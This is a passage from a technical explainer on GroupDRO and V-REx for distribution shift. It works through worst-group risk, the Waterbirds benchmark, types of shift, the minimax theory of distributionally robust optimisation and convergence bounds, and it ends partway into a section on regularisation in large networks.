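# GroupDRO and V-REx: training for the worst case under distribution shift

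## Distribution shift and the average-loss objective

GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) and V-REx (variance risk extrapolation) are methods for training machine-learning models to stay accurate under *distribution shift*, when the data they are used on differ from their training data. Such shifts are common. For example, a hospital may use a tumour detector trained on other hospitals' slides, or a comment filter may be applied to more posts about a minority than its training data contained. Both methods require training data already sorted into labelled groups, and both change the usual training objective of minimising the average loss. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) adapted GroupDRO to large neural networks, and *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger and colleagues, 2020)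 introduced V-REx.

### Loss, risk and the average

A model with parameters $\theta$ takes an input $x$, such as a photograph, and produces a prediction $f_\theta(x)$ of a label $y$, such as the kind of bird in it. The *loss* $\ell(f_\theta(x), y)$ measures how bad the prediction is. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.30 when it is 0.1.

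A *group* is any labelled part of the training data whose loss one tracks separately. An *environment* is a group that reflects where or how someone collected the data, for instance one hospital or one camera; many papers say *domain* instead. If $P_e$ is the distribution that produces the examples in group $e$, the *risk* on that group is the expected loss

$$R_e(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_e}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big].$$

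$P_e$ is not known exactly, so training uses an estimate $\hat R_e$, the average loss over the $n_e$ training examples in the group.

The standard training method is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), which looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over all $n$ training examples. If every example belongs to exactly one group, one can sort that average by group:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) \;=\; \sum_e \frac{n_e}{n}\,\hat R_e(\theta).$$

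Each group therefore counts in proportion to its size. Suppose group 1 makes up 95% of the training data and group 2 makes up 5%. Model A has a risk of 0.05 on group 1 and 2.0 on group 2, so its average risk is $0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 2.0 = 0.1475$. Model B has a risk of 0.2 on both groups, so its average is 0.2. ERM selects A, although A's risk on group 2 is ten times B's. If group 2 then grows to 10% of the data in use, A's average risk rises to 0.245 while B's stays at 0.2. The two averages are equal when group 2 makes up about 7.7% of the data, so a fairly modest change in the mix is enough to make A the worse model on average.

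### Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues built an image dataset, Waterbirds, to produce this situation on purpose. They took photographs from an existing collection of bird species, cut each bird out along its outline and pasted it onto a new scene: ocean or a natural lake for water, bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. The label is "waterbird" for seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, and "landbird" for everything else. In the training set they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups, whose sizes appear in Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*:

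| Group | Training images | Share of the 4,795 |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |

The image background here is a *spurious feature*, one that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. A classifier that ignored the bird and called every water scene a waterbird would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%, and wrong on the other 240. Krueger and colleagues mention a less artificial case, in which an image recogniser failed on cows at the beach because it relied on backgrounds such as grass.

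Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds with ERM. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its *worst-group accuracy*, the test accuracy on the group where it did worst, was 60.0%. The test set divides each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds so that the rare groups have enough images to measure, but the 97.3% average weights the groups by their proportions in the training set. A group with 1.2% of the weight can therefore have an error rate of 40% and add less than half a percentage point to the average error. The network had classified every training image correctly, including those in the rare groups, so its low worst-group accuracy was a failure to generalize to new images.

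The 60.0% worst-group accuracy depends on the training recipe. Roder and Schweighofer trained the same type of network with ERM, using randomly cropped and flipped images and stopping based on validation accuracy, and got a worst-group accuracy of 74.9%. They also tested large general-purpose models without training them on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 31.5% for CLIP, which matches images to text, 38.0% for the segmentation model SAM 3, and 70.6% for the vision-language model Qwen3-VL with a prompt to ignore the background. CLIP and SAM 3 also had low average accuracy (60.0% and 64.1%), so backgrounds probably don't explain all their errors.

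Worst-group accuracy is the usual metric in this field. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets and found that raising worst-group accuracy can lower other useful metrics, such as worst-case precision (precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct).

### New proportions and new environments

Waterbirds tests a model on groups it saw in training, but in different proportions. Testing it on something entirely new is a different problem. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, describes both problems in one framework. It treats the training data and the test data as *mixtures* of environments, meaning weighted combinations with non-negative weights that sum to one. In a *subpopulation shift*, every group in the test data also appears in training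 and only the weights change. In a *domain shift*, the test data come from an environment that had zero weight in training.

One example of a subpopulation shift involves a classifier of toxic online comments, with comments grouped by which of eight demographic identities they mention and whether they are toxic. An ERM model classified 92.2% of comments correctly overall, but only 56.0% in the worst group. An example of a domain shift involves a model that detects tumours in patches of lymph-node tissue. Its accuracy was 93.2% on new patches from the hospitals in its training data and 70.3% on patches from another hospital. Earlier work on similar slides suggests that differences in staining are the main source of variation between hospitals.

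A drop like that can overstate the effect of the shift, because the new hospital's slides might be harder to read. Koh and colleagues controlled for difficulty where they could. On a task of classifying land use from satellite images, a model trained on images from before 2013 reached 32.3% accuracy in its worst region on images from 2016 and later. A model whose training data included some of the later images reached 48.6% on the same kind of test, so the difficulty of the later images does not fully explain the lower score. This dataset also mixes the two kinds of shift, since the test years are new but the regions are not. In one comparison, ERM accuracy was 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, which has far fewer training images.

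Definitions of these terms vary between papers. Yang and colleagues count attribute values missing from training as a type of subpopulation shift, whereas under the definitions above, a test on an entirely unseen environment is a domain shift.

### Changed inputs and changed labels

Whether the groups are old or new, a shift can change different parts of the distribution. Any distribution over inputs and labels factors as $P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)$, where $P(X)$ is how often each input occurs and $P(Y\mid X)$ is how likely each label is given that input. A change in $P(X)$ alone is a *covariate shift*. A change in $P(Y\mid X)$ is a *concept shift*, in which the same input has a different correct answer.

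Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, give examples of covariate shift and concept shift from the same task, predicting from US census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. For the covariate shift, they stayed within California, drew 80% of the training sample from people aged 25 or under, and reversed the proportions in the test sample. For the concept shift, they trained a model on California and tested it on Puerto Rico, where a person with the same recorded education and occupation may well earn less because of economic conditions missing from the records. Accuracy fell by 11.2 percentage points in the age shift and by 10.3 points in the move to Puerto Rico. When they decomposed the drops, they attributed none of the age drop to a change in $P(Y\mid X)$, but 89% of the Puerto Rico drop.

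Concept shift seems to be the norm in this kind of data. Liu and colleagues examined 169 pairs of training and test populations in which accuracy dropped by more than eight points, and found that changes in $P(Y\mid X)$ were the main cause of the drop in at least 80% of them. They expect such changes to be rarer with images, because people label a photograph from the same pixels that the model receives.

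People often run the two distinctions together, as if changed proportions always meant covariate shift and a new environment always meant concept shift. In fact all four combinations occur:

| | Mainly $P(X)$ changes | $P(Y\mid X)$ changes |
|---|---|---|
| Known groups, new proportions | Waterbirds, with more birds on the "wrong" background | Training data from California and Puerto Rico, without a record of place, in a new ratio |
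| New environment | Slides from a new hospital with different staining | A model trained on California alone, used in Puerto Rico |

The top right cell is the least obvious. Suppose that people with a certain census profile earn more than $50,000 with probability 0.7 in California and 0.3 in Puerto Rico, and that the profile is equally common in both places. If 90% of the data comes from California, the overall probability for that profile is 0.66. If only 10% does, the probability is 0.34, and the better prediction changes from yes to no even though neither place has changed. A model without location as an input must also be wrong about most people with this profile in one of the two places, the kind of trade-off Liu and colleagues warn about.

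Waterbirds belongs in the left column because the bird determines the label regardless of the background. For a model that uses only the background, however, the change from training to test is a concept shift. In the training set, 85% of the images with a water background (1,057 of 1,241) contain a waterbird, whereas in the test set the background carries no information about the label.

The distinction also has a technical limit. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that the usual definition of a change in $P(Y\mid X)$ fails where the training and test inputs do not overlap, because there is no shared input at which to compare the labels.

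### Why a method has to choose its shifts

No training method can prepare a model for every shift. Under concept shift, for example, whatever label a classifier gives an input, some possible test distribution makes a different label correct. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) concludes that the only remedy for arbitrary changes of this kind is further learning after the change, possibly from new labelled examples.

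Unfamiliar inputs are just as troublesome, since the training data don't constrain their labels. *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022) proves that if the features learned in one environment are useful in some new environment, they do worse than a constant guess in infinitely many others. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) covers impossibility theorems showing that, in some cases, no amount of labelled training data can make up for the lack of a sample from the test distribution.

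In Waterbirds, removing the 240 images in the two rare groups leaves only images where the bird matches the background, so classifying the bird and classifying the background fit the labels equally well. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) restates a general result from earlier work, that two causal models can produce identical training data but differ in which feature is stable. When Roder and Schweighofer removed these images, the worst-group accuracy of ERM fell from 74.9% to 33.4%. That is a large drop for removing 5% of the images, and it suggests that a robust method can depend heavily on a few examples that break the pattern.

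A method therefore has to assume which shifts are possible. The *uncertainty set* is the set of test distributions it tries to guard against, and the aim is to minimize the highest risk over that set. The set can be too large. If it contained every distribution over two labels, the best strategy under the cross-entropy loss would be to give both labels a probability of 0.5 on every input, which guarantees a loss of about 0.69 but gives no useful predictions. Sagawa and colleagues describe a milder form of this problem for sets that contain every distribution within some distance of the training data, where the worst distribution may be so implausible that guarding against it makes the model needlessly pessimistic. Group labels allow a narrower set, based on differences that someone has reason to expect.

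GroupDRO minimises the risk of the worst training group, which is equivalent to minimising the worst-case risk over all mixtures of the training groups. V-REx assumes that future environments may differ in the same ways as the training environments but by more, so it penalises differences in risk between the training environments.

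## GroupDRO: minimising the risk of the worst group

GroupDRO belongs to *distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO), a family of methods that goes back to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on an inventory problem. A DRO method minimises the highest risk over its uncertainty set $\mathcal{Q}$:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big].$$

Here $\sup$ stands for the supremum, the highest value over the set. If the true test distribution lies in $\mathcal{Q}$, the test risk cannot exceed this value, so a low value guarantees a low test risk. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the training distribution, the problem reduces to ordinary risk minimisation.

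### Balls around the training distribution

One common choice for $\mathcal{Q}$ is every distribution within some distance of the training distribution $P$. The distance is often an *f-divergence*,

$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[f(r(x,y))\big],$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the factor by which an example is more frequent under $Q$ than under $P$, and $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. Taking $f(r)=r\ln r$ gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $f(r)=(r-1)^2$ gives the Pearson divergence. The uncertainty set is then the "ball" of distributions with $D_f(Q\,\|\,P)\le\delta$. Finding the worst distribution in the ball amounts to reweighting individual examples. The weights must average 1, and $\delta$ limits how far they can spread.

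Similar examples can get very different weights, so the worst distribution favours the examples with the highest loss, including mislabelled and meaningless ones. *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a toy corpus of six sentences, one of them ungrammatical. It uses a related uncertainty set that contains every subpopulation of sentences above a minimum size. If that minimum is low enough, the most robust language model gives all six sentences the same probability, including the ungrammatical one.

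Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that training a classifier for the worst case within a divergence ball around the training distribution tends to produce the classifier that is best for the training distribution itself, which ERM already aims to find.

The argument is simplest when the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction. The worst distribution in the ball then moves as much weight as possible from correct predictions to errors, and the amount it can move depends only on the error rate. For the Pearson divergence, a classifier with an error rate of $\epsilon$ on the training distribution has a worst-case error rate of

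$$\epsilon+\sqrt{\delta\,\epsilon(1-\epsilon)}$$

until this reaches 1. With $\delta=0.5$, an error rate of 10% becomes 31% in the worst case, and 20% becomes 48%. The worst-case figure always rises with the ordinary one, so both rank classifiers in the same order. Hu and colleagues proved this for f-divergences in general.

Classifiers train on smoother losses such as cross-entropy, for which Hu and colleagues give two results. If the model can represent any function and the training distribution is known exactly, some solution of the robust problem makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution. With limited data and a model that outputs a single number, any solution of the robust problem is also a stationary point (where the gradient is zero) of ordinary training with a steeper loss, one that grows faster on badly wrong predictions. A steeper loss mostly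 makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers. In regression, by contrast, the same loss usually applies in training and testing, so the ball can give real robustness, though outliers remain a problem.

### From single examples to groups

Statisticians had already studied robustness to the worst group. In *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2014) considered linear regression where the true coefficients differ between groups of data, such as data from different periods. They looked for the single set of coefficients whose lowest explained variance across the groups is as high as possible.

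In one of their examples, the first coefficient is always 1 and the second varies evenly between −4 and 6. Least squares on the pooled data gives the averages, (1, 1). In each group, (1, 1) explains a variance equal to twice the group's second coefficient. This is −8 in the worst group, where predicting zero every time would do much better. The maximin solution is (1, 0), which keeps the stable effect, drops the one that changes sign, and explains a variance of 1 in every group. In general, when the predictors are uncorrelated and equally scaled, the maximin solution is the point closest to zero among all mixtures of the groups' coefficient vectors.

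This is close to GroupDRO, and *Statistical Inference for Maximin Effects* (2020) describes the maximin effect as a group distributionally robust model. But the maximin effect uses explained variance, which compares each group's error with the error of predicting zero in that group, while GroupDRO uses the risk itself. Minimising the largest squared error would give (1, 1) again, since 1 is the midpoint between −4 and 6. GroupDRO therefore does not automatically discard effects that change sign.

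Hu and colleagues introduced groups into DRO to address the problem with the divergence ball. The user sorts the training examples into groups, for instance by class or by time and place of collection, and assumes that only the groups' proportions will change. The divergence limit then applies to these proportions, so all examples in a group share one weight.

They tested this with linear classifiers on eight datasets, using the classes as groups, and measured the error rate under the worst reweighting of the classes within the limit. On the Adult census dataset, this worst-case error was 30.4% for ERM, 30.4% for the ball and 19.1% for the group method. The ordinary error rates were 15.3%, 15.4% and 18.7%, so compared with ERM, the group method's error was about three points higher on average and eleven points lower in the worst case. The group method had the lowest worst-case error on seven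 of the eight datasets and roughly tied with ERM on the other. The ball beat ERM on only two.

Oren and colleagues applied the same idea to language models, with topics as the groups. They capped each topic's share of the test data at a fixed multiple of its training share, and subtracted from each topic's loss an estimate of how hard that topic is to predict. Sagawa and colleagues removed the cap and used the plain loss, which gives the usual form of GroupDRO.

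### Why the worst mixture is a single group

Suppose there are $m$ groups with distributions $P_1,\dots,P_m$. GroupDRO's uncertainty set contains every mixture of them:

$$\mathcal{Q}=\Big\{\sum_{e=1}^m q_e P_e \;:\; q_e\ge 0,\ \sum_{e=1}^m q_e=1\Big\}.$$

The risk on a mixture is the same weighted average of the group risks, $\sum_e q_e R_e(\theta)$. A weighted average with non-negative weights cannot exceed its largest term, and it equals that term when all the weight is on the worst group. For example, if three groups have risks of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, no mixture has a risk above 0.9, and the third group alone reaches it. The DRO problem therefore simplifies to

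$$\min_\theta\;\max_{e}\;R_e(\theta).$$

In practice, training uses the estimates $\hat R_e$. The model does not take the group labels as input, so it does not need them at test time.

The objective no longer depends on group sizes. In the earlier comparison between model A (risks of 0.05 and 2.0) and model B (0.2 on both groups), GroupDRO selects B whether the second group is 5% of the training data or 50%. Size still affects how accurately $\hat R_e$ estimates $R_e$, which matters a lot for a group of 56 images.

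This set is larger than a typical divergence ball in one way, since it allows a group with 1.2% of the training data to become 100% of the test data. It is also much more restricted, because a distribution in it has only $m-1$ free proportions instead of a separate weight for every example. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) shows that when all groups have the same number of training examples, GroupDRO is a special case of a DRO problem whose uncertainty set is defined by preserving distances between points. The distances are set up so that only whole groups qualify.

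### A two-group example

Suppose group A makes up 90% of the training data and its target is always 0, while group B makes up 10% and its target is always 1. The model cannot distinguish the groups and predicts the same number $t$ for every example. Under squared loss, the risks are $R_A=t^2$ and $R_B=(1-t)^2$.

ERM minimises $0.9t^2+0.1(1-t)^2$. The derivative is $1.8t-0.2(1-t)$, which is zero at $t=0.1$. GroupDRO minimises the larger of the two risks. Below $t=0.5$ the larger risk is $R_B$, which falls as $t$ rises, and above $t=0.5$ it is $R_A$, which rises with $t$, so the minimum is at $t=0.5$.

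| Prediction $t$ | Risk on A | Risk on B | Average at 90/10 | Worst-group risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ERM) | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 (GroupDRO) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

GroupDRO cuts the worst-group risk by more than two thirds, but it nearly triples the average risk on the training mix. The two models have the same average risk when B makes up 30% of the test data, and GroupDRO's is lower when B's share is larger.

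Someone who considers a test set made up entirely of group B implausible could use Hu and colleagues' version, which limits how far the proportions can move. With the Pearson divergence and $\delta=0.5$, B's share can rise from 10% to about 31%. The solution is then $t\approx0.31$, with risks of about 0.10 and 0.47. Raising $\delta$ to about 1.8 gives the GroupDRO solution. For small enough $\delta$, Hu and colleagues showed that the worst-case risk equals

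$$R(\theta)+\sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_e p_e\,(R_e(\theta)-R(\theta))^2},$$

where $p_e$ is group $e$'s share of the training data and $R$ is the average risk. The second term is $\sqrt{\delta}$ times the standard deviation of the group risks. For the ERM solution, that standard deviation is 0.24, so the worst-case risk is $0.09+0.71\times0.24\approx0.26$. Guarding against limited changes in the mix is thus the same as penalising unequal risks, which is close to what V-REx does.

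Each group here is perfectly predictable on its own. If one had noisier labels, its risk could stay high no matter how well the model fitted it.

### Could fixed weights do the same?

A simpler way to help a small group is to give it more weight in the average and then train as usual. In the example, putting weight $w$ on B and $1-w$ on A gives the solution $t=w$. Equal weights therefore give $t=0.5$, which is also the GroupDRO solution.

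That happens because the example is symmetric. Suppose group B is split into B1 and B2, both still with target 1. Weighting the three groups equally gives $t=2/3$, with a risk of 0.44 on A and 0.11 on each of the others. GroupDRO still gives $t=0.5$, because listing the same risk twice does not change the maximum. Weights of 0.5 on A and 0.25 on each half of B would also give $t=0.5$, but one cannot determine those weights from the group sizes and the number of groups.

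Sagawa and colleagues proved that suitable weights always exist when the loss is convex in the parameters. Their argument uses the weighted risk

$$L(\theta,q)=\sum_e q_e R_e(\theta).$$

GroupDRO solves $\min_\theta\max_q L(\theta,q)$, where the weights respond to the model. One can also reverse the order and solve $\max_q\min_\theta L(\theta,q)$, where the model responds to the weights. The reversed problem never has a higher value, since minimising is easier with the weights already known. If the loss is continuous and convex, and the parameters range over a closed, bounded, convex set, a minimax theorem makes the two values equal. There is then a *saddle point* $(\theta^*,q^*)$, which satisfies

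$$L(\theta^*,q)\;\le\;L(\theta^*,q^*)\;\le\;L(\theta,q^*)\qquad\text{for all }\theta\text{ and }q.$$

The left inequality means that $q^*$ is a worst mixture for the model $\theta^*$. The right inequality means that $\theta^*$ minimises the average loss under the fixed weights $q^*$, so ordinary weighted training could have found it.

In the two-group example, the lowest attainable weighted risk with weight $w$ on B is $w(1-w)$. This peaks at $w=0.5$ with a value of 0.25, which is also the lowest attainable worst-group risk. So $q^*$ is the mixture of groups for which the lowest attainable risk is highest.

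Fixed weights are still not a practical substitute, because finding $q^*$ is as hard as solving the GroupDRO problem. Even with the right weights, minimising the weighted risk may not identify the robust model when several models tie. If the risks were $t$ and $1-t$ instead of the squares, equal weights would give every $t$ between 0 and 1 the same weighted risk, but only $t=0.5$ would minimise the worst-group risk.

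Without convexity, suitable weights may not exist at all. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with two data points, in which the GroupDRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6 but every choice of weights leads to a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0. A simplified version with three candidate models shows why:

| Model | Loss on point 1 | Loss on point 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 1 | 1 |
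| Middle | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Right | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Under any weights that sum to one, the middle model has a weighted loss of 0.6. The left model's weighted loss is the weight on point 2, and the right model's is the weight on point 1. One of these weights is at most 0.5, so one of the outer models always has a lower weighted loss than the middle one. Under some regularity conditions, there are weights that make the GroupDRO solution a stationary point of the weighted loss, but this point need not be a minimum, and training may well move away from it.

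Randomising between models can restore the equality. Choosing between the left and right models with a fair coin gives an expected loss of 0.5 on each point, lower than the middle model's 0.6. Randomising is of limited use, however, to someone who has to deploy a single network.

### The training algorithm

Computing every group's risk exactly at each step would be slow on a large dataset. Estimating the risks from a few examples and training on whichever group looks worst is faster, but the choice of group is noisy, and the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Oren and colleagues instead kept a running average of each topic's past losses and put as much weight as the cap allowed on the topics with the highest averages. Their method has no convergence guarantee, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings.

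Sagawa and colleagues change the weights gradually. Their algorithm stores the parameters $\theta$ and one weight $q_e$ per group, and repeats four steps:

1. Choose a group $e$ uniformly at random and draw a training example $(x,y)$ from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y))$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to one.
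4. Take a gradient step scaled by the group's new weight: $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,q_e\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y)$.

Suppose GroupDRO updates both group weights at once, starting from (0.5, 0.5), with losses of 0.2 and 1.0 and $\eta_q=1$. Multiplying each weight by the exponential of its group's loss gives $0.5e^{0.2}\approx0.611$ and $0.5e^{1.0}\approx1.359$. Their sum is 1.970, so the new weights are about 0.31 and 0.69. If the algorithm had drawn an example from only the second group, the weights would have become about 0.27 and 0.73.

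Only the difference between the losses affects the weight update, since adding the same amount to both losses multiplies both weights by the same factor. The ERM solution of the two-group example has risks of 0.01 and 0.81, which also differ by 0.8, so starting from equal weights the update again gives 0.31 and 0.69. At $t=0.1$ the gradients are 0.2 for A and −1.8 for B. Their weighted sum is about −1.18, so with $\eta_\theta=0.1$, $t$ moves from 0.1 to about 0.22. At $t=0.5$ the losses are equal, so the weights stop changing. If the weights are also equal, the gradients cancel and $t$ stays at 0.5.

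A group's weight is proportional to the exponential of its total loss over all updates so far. If the losses stayed at 0.2 and 1.0, the second group's weight would reach about 0.92 after three updates. Weight shifts back to the first group only when that group starts to have the higher loss.

In their experiments, Sagawa and colleagues used small batches of examples instead of single ones and added momentum to the parameter updates. The running time was within 5% of that of ordinary stochastic gradient descent, because computing the loss and its gradient takes most of the time in both methods.

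### How fast it converges

Let $\bar\theta_T$ be the average of the parameters over $T$ steps, and let $\varepsilon_T$ be the amount by which its worst-group risk exceeds the lowest attainable one. Sagawa and colleagues proved that

$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_T]\;\le\;2m\sqrt{\frac{10\,\big(B_\Theta^2B_\nabla^2+B_\ell^2\ln m\big)}{T}}.$$

The result assumes that the loss is convex in the parameters, lies between 0 and $B_\ell$, and has gradients of length at most $B_\nabla$. It also assumes that the parameters stay in a convex set whose points are all at most $B_\Theta$ from the origin.

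The error shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$, the standard rate for stochastic methods of this kind, so halving it takes four times as many steps. The factor $m$ in front makes the number of steps grow quickly with the number of groups, and reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $m^2\ln m/\varepsilon^2$ steps. With all three constants equal to 1 and a target error of 0.1, the bound gives about 153,000 steps for 4 groups and about 85 million for 64. These are worst-case figures, and actual runs may need far fewer steps.

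The factor comes from sampling the groups uniformly. Each step gives information about only one of the $m$ groups, so an unbiased estimate has to multiply that group's loss by $m$, which makes the estimate very noisy. Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, reduce the noise by drawing group $e$ with probability $q_e$. The parameter step then needs no extra weighting, because high-weight groups are drawn more often. To keep the weight update unbiased, they divide the observed loss by $q_e$. This technique comes from *multi-armed bandit* problems, in which an algorithm observes only the outcome of the option it chose.

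The number of steps falls to the order of $m\ln m/\varepsilon^2$. With the same constants and target as before, their bound gives about 3,000 steps for 4 groups and 107,000 for 64. In experiments with linear models, their algorithms also converged faster than Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm on census data with six groups and on synthetic data with 10, 50 and 100 groups. On the synthetic data, the advantage grew with the number of groups.

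Soma and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. They constructed problems in which one unidentified group may have a slightly higher average loss than the others. Detecting a difference of size $\gamma$ takes about $1/\gamma^2$ examples from that group, and because the algorithm doesn't know which group it is, it needs that many from nearly every group. Any algorithm therefore needs at least on the order of $m/\varepsilon^2$ examples.

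They first claimed to match this limit exactly. Their 2025 revision, *Near-Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, proves the fastest rate only for a weaker measure of error, which leaves a logarithmic gap.

Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022), in *On-Demand Sampling*, asked how much data is necessary for good performance on new examples from every group, if the algorithm can request more data from any group as it goes. Their answer is on the order of

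$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(D+m\ln\frac{m}{\delta}\Big)$$

examples, where $D$ measures the size of the set of possible models and $\delta$ is now the probability of failure. Learning a single group takes about $D/\varepsilon^2$, so the extra groups add to the cost instead of multiplying it. For a rough comparison, take $D=1000$, ten groups and $\delta=0.05$. The expression in brackets is then about 1,050. An earlier bound for a closely related problem, in which the algorithm collects all its data in one batch, multiplies $D$ by the number of groups and gives about 10,050.

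In *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) objected that Soma and colleagues and Haghtalab and colleagues had overlooked a statistical dependence in their analyses. The groups an algorithm samples change the model, which determines the losses the algorithm observes next, so a proof cannot treat those losses as fixed in advance. Haghtalab and colleagues corrected what they called a minor mistake in one lemma in 2023 and revised their paper again in 2024.

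Zhang and colleagues gave two algorithms. One draws an example from every group at each step, and the other draws a single example per step. Both need on the order of $m\ln m/\varepsilon^2$ examples, and the guarantee holds with high probability as well as on average. The rate seems reliable, since three research teams reached nearly the same figure by different methods.

| Source | How it samples | Examples needed, ignoring constants |
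|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | One example from a uniformly chosen group | $m^2\ln m/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Soma and colleagues | One example from a group chosen by weight | $m\ln m/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Haghtalab and colleagues | On demand from any group | $(D+m\ln(m/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Zhang and colleagues | One example from every group, or one in total | $m\ln m/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Lower limit (Soma and colleagues) | Any method | $m/\varepsilon^2$ |

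Most of these results assume that data from every group are freely available, which is rarely true of small groups. When groups have different amounts of data, Zhang and colleagues propose drawing larger batches from the larger groups. The error on group $e$ then shrinks roughly as $1/n_{\min}+1/\sqrt{n_e}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest group. A group with up to $n_{\min}^2$ examples therefore does nearly as well as it would with a model trained on that group alone. In Waterbirds, where the smallest group has 56 examples, this applies to groups of up to 3,136 examples.

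They also consider minimising the average risk of the $k$ worst groups, which stops one unusual group from dominating training. Setting $k=1$ gives GroupDRO.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Requesting new data after every step is often impractical, for example when people have to label it. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025) showed in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* that, for $m$ groups, an algorithm can make its requests in about $\sqrt m$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors, and still need only a near-optimal amount of data. For 100 groups, that means about ten rounds, times those factors.

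When label noise is limited, learning a single distribution can take only on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ examples instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026) proved in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* that this saving disappears when learning several distributions together. The number of examples needed returns to the order of $m/\varepsilon^2$ unless the algorithm learns each distribution separately. Sharing data between groups can therefore be a disadvantage when high accuracy matters and the labels are fairly clean.

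Manoj and Patel (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Linear Regression With Block Lewis Weights*, found a faster algorithm for least-squares regression on a fixed training set. It solves a series of ordinary weighted regressions, and the number of regressions grows only as the cube root of the number of groups (or of the rank of the data matrix, if that is smaller). They also give algorithms for objectives between the average and the worst-group loss, which would suit someone unwilling to accept the trade-off in the two-group example.

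*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) instead changes the objective to allow for shifts within each group as well as between groups. Before each update, the algorithm replaces every training example with a nearby variant that has a higher loss, subject to a penalty on how far the example moves. It then updates the group weights and the parameters much as GroupDRO does.

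### What the bounds leave out for deep networks

The convergence guarantees above assume a convex loss, but the loss of a deep network is not convex in its parameters. Without convexity, the algorithm may settle on parameters whose worst-group risk is far above the lowest attainable, and averaging the parameters over a training run may produce a poor network even if the individual networks were good. Soma and colleagues report that their algorithms also outperform the earlier one in deep learning experiments, but their theory does not cover this case.

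Many of the bounds also assume fresh examples. With four groups, the 153,000 steps computed earlier would draw about 38,000 examples from each group. The smallest Waterbirds group has only 56 images, so each image would be drawn nearly 700 times. When examples are drawn repeatedly from a fixed training set, the guarantee applies to the risk on that set, which a large network can push close to zero for every group by fitting each image. ERM and GroupDRO then have almost the same training objective, so the difference between them must come from something else.

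## Why GroupDRO needs regularisation in large networks

When Sagawa and colleagues applied GroupDRO to standard image and text models, it usually helped only with strong *regularisation*, meaning anything that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely.

### The argument

Their explanation has four steps:

1. A large network can bring the loss close to zero on every training example.
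2. The loss on every group is then close to zero too. Because losses are never negative, a group that makes up a share $p$ of the training data has a training risk of at most $1/p$ times the average. For the smallest Waterbirds group, $1/p$ is about 86, so an average loss of 0.0001 means a loss of at most 0.0086 on that group.
3. Neither the average loss nor the worst-group loss can go below zero. A network that fits everything is therefore close to optimal for both ERM and GroupDRO.
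4. Any remaining failure on a group comes from its *generalisation gap* $\delta_e$, the difference between its true risk and its training risk:

$$R_e(\theta)=\hat R_e(\theta)+\delta_e(\theta).$$

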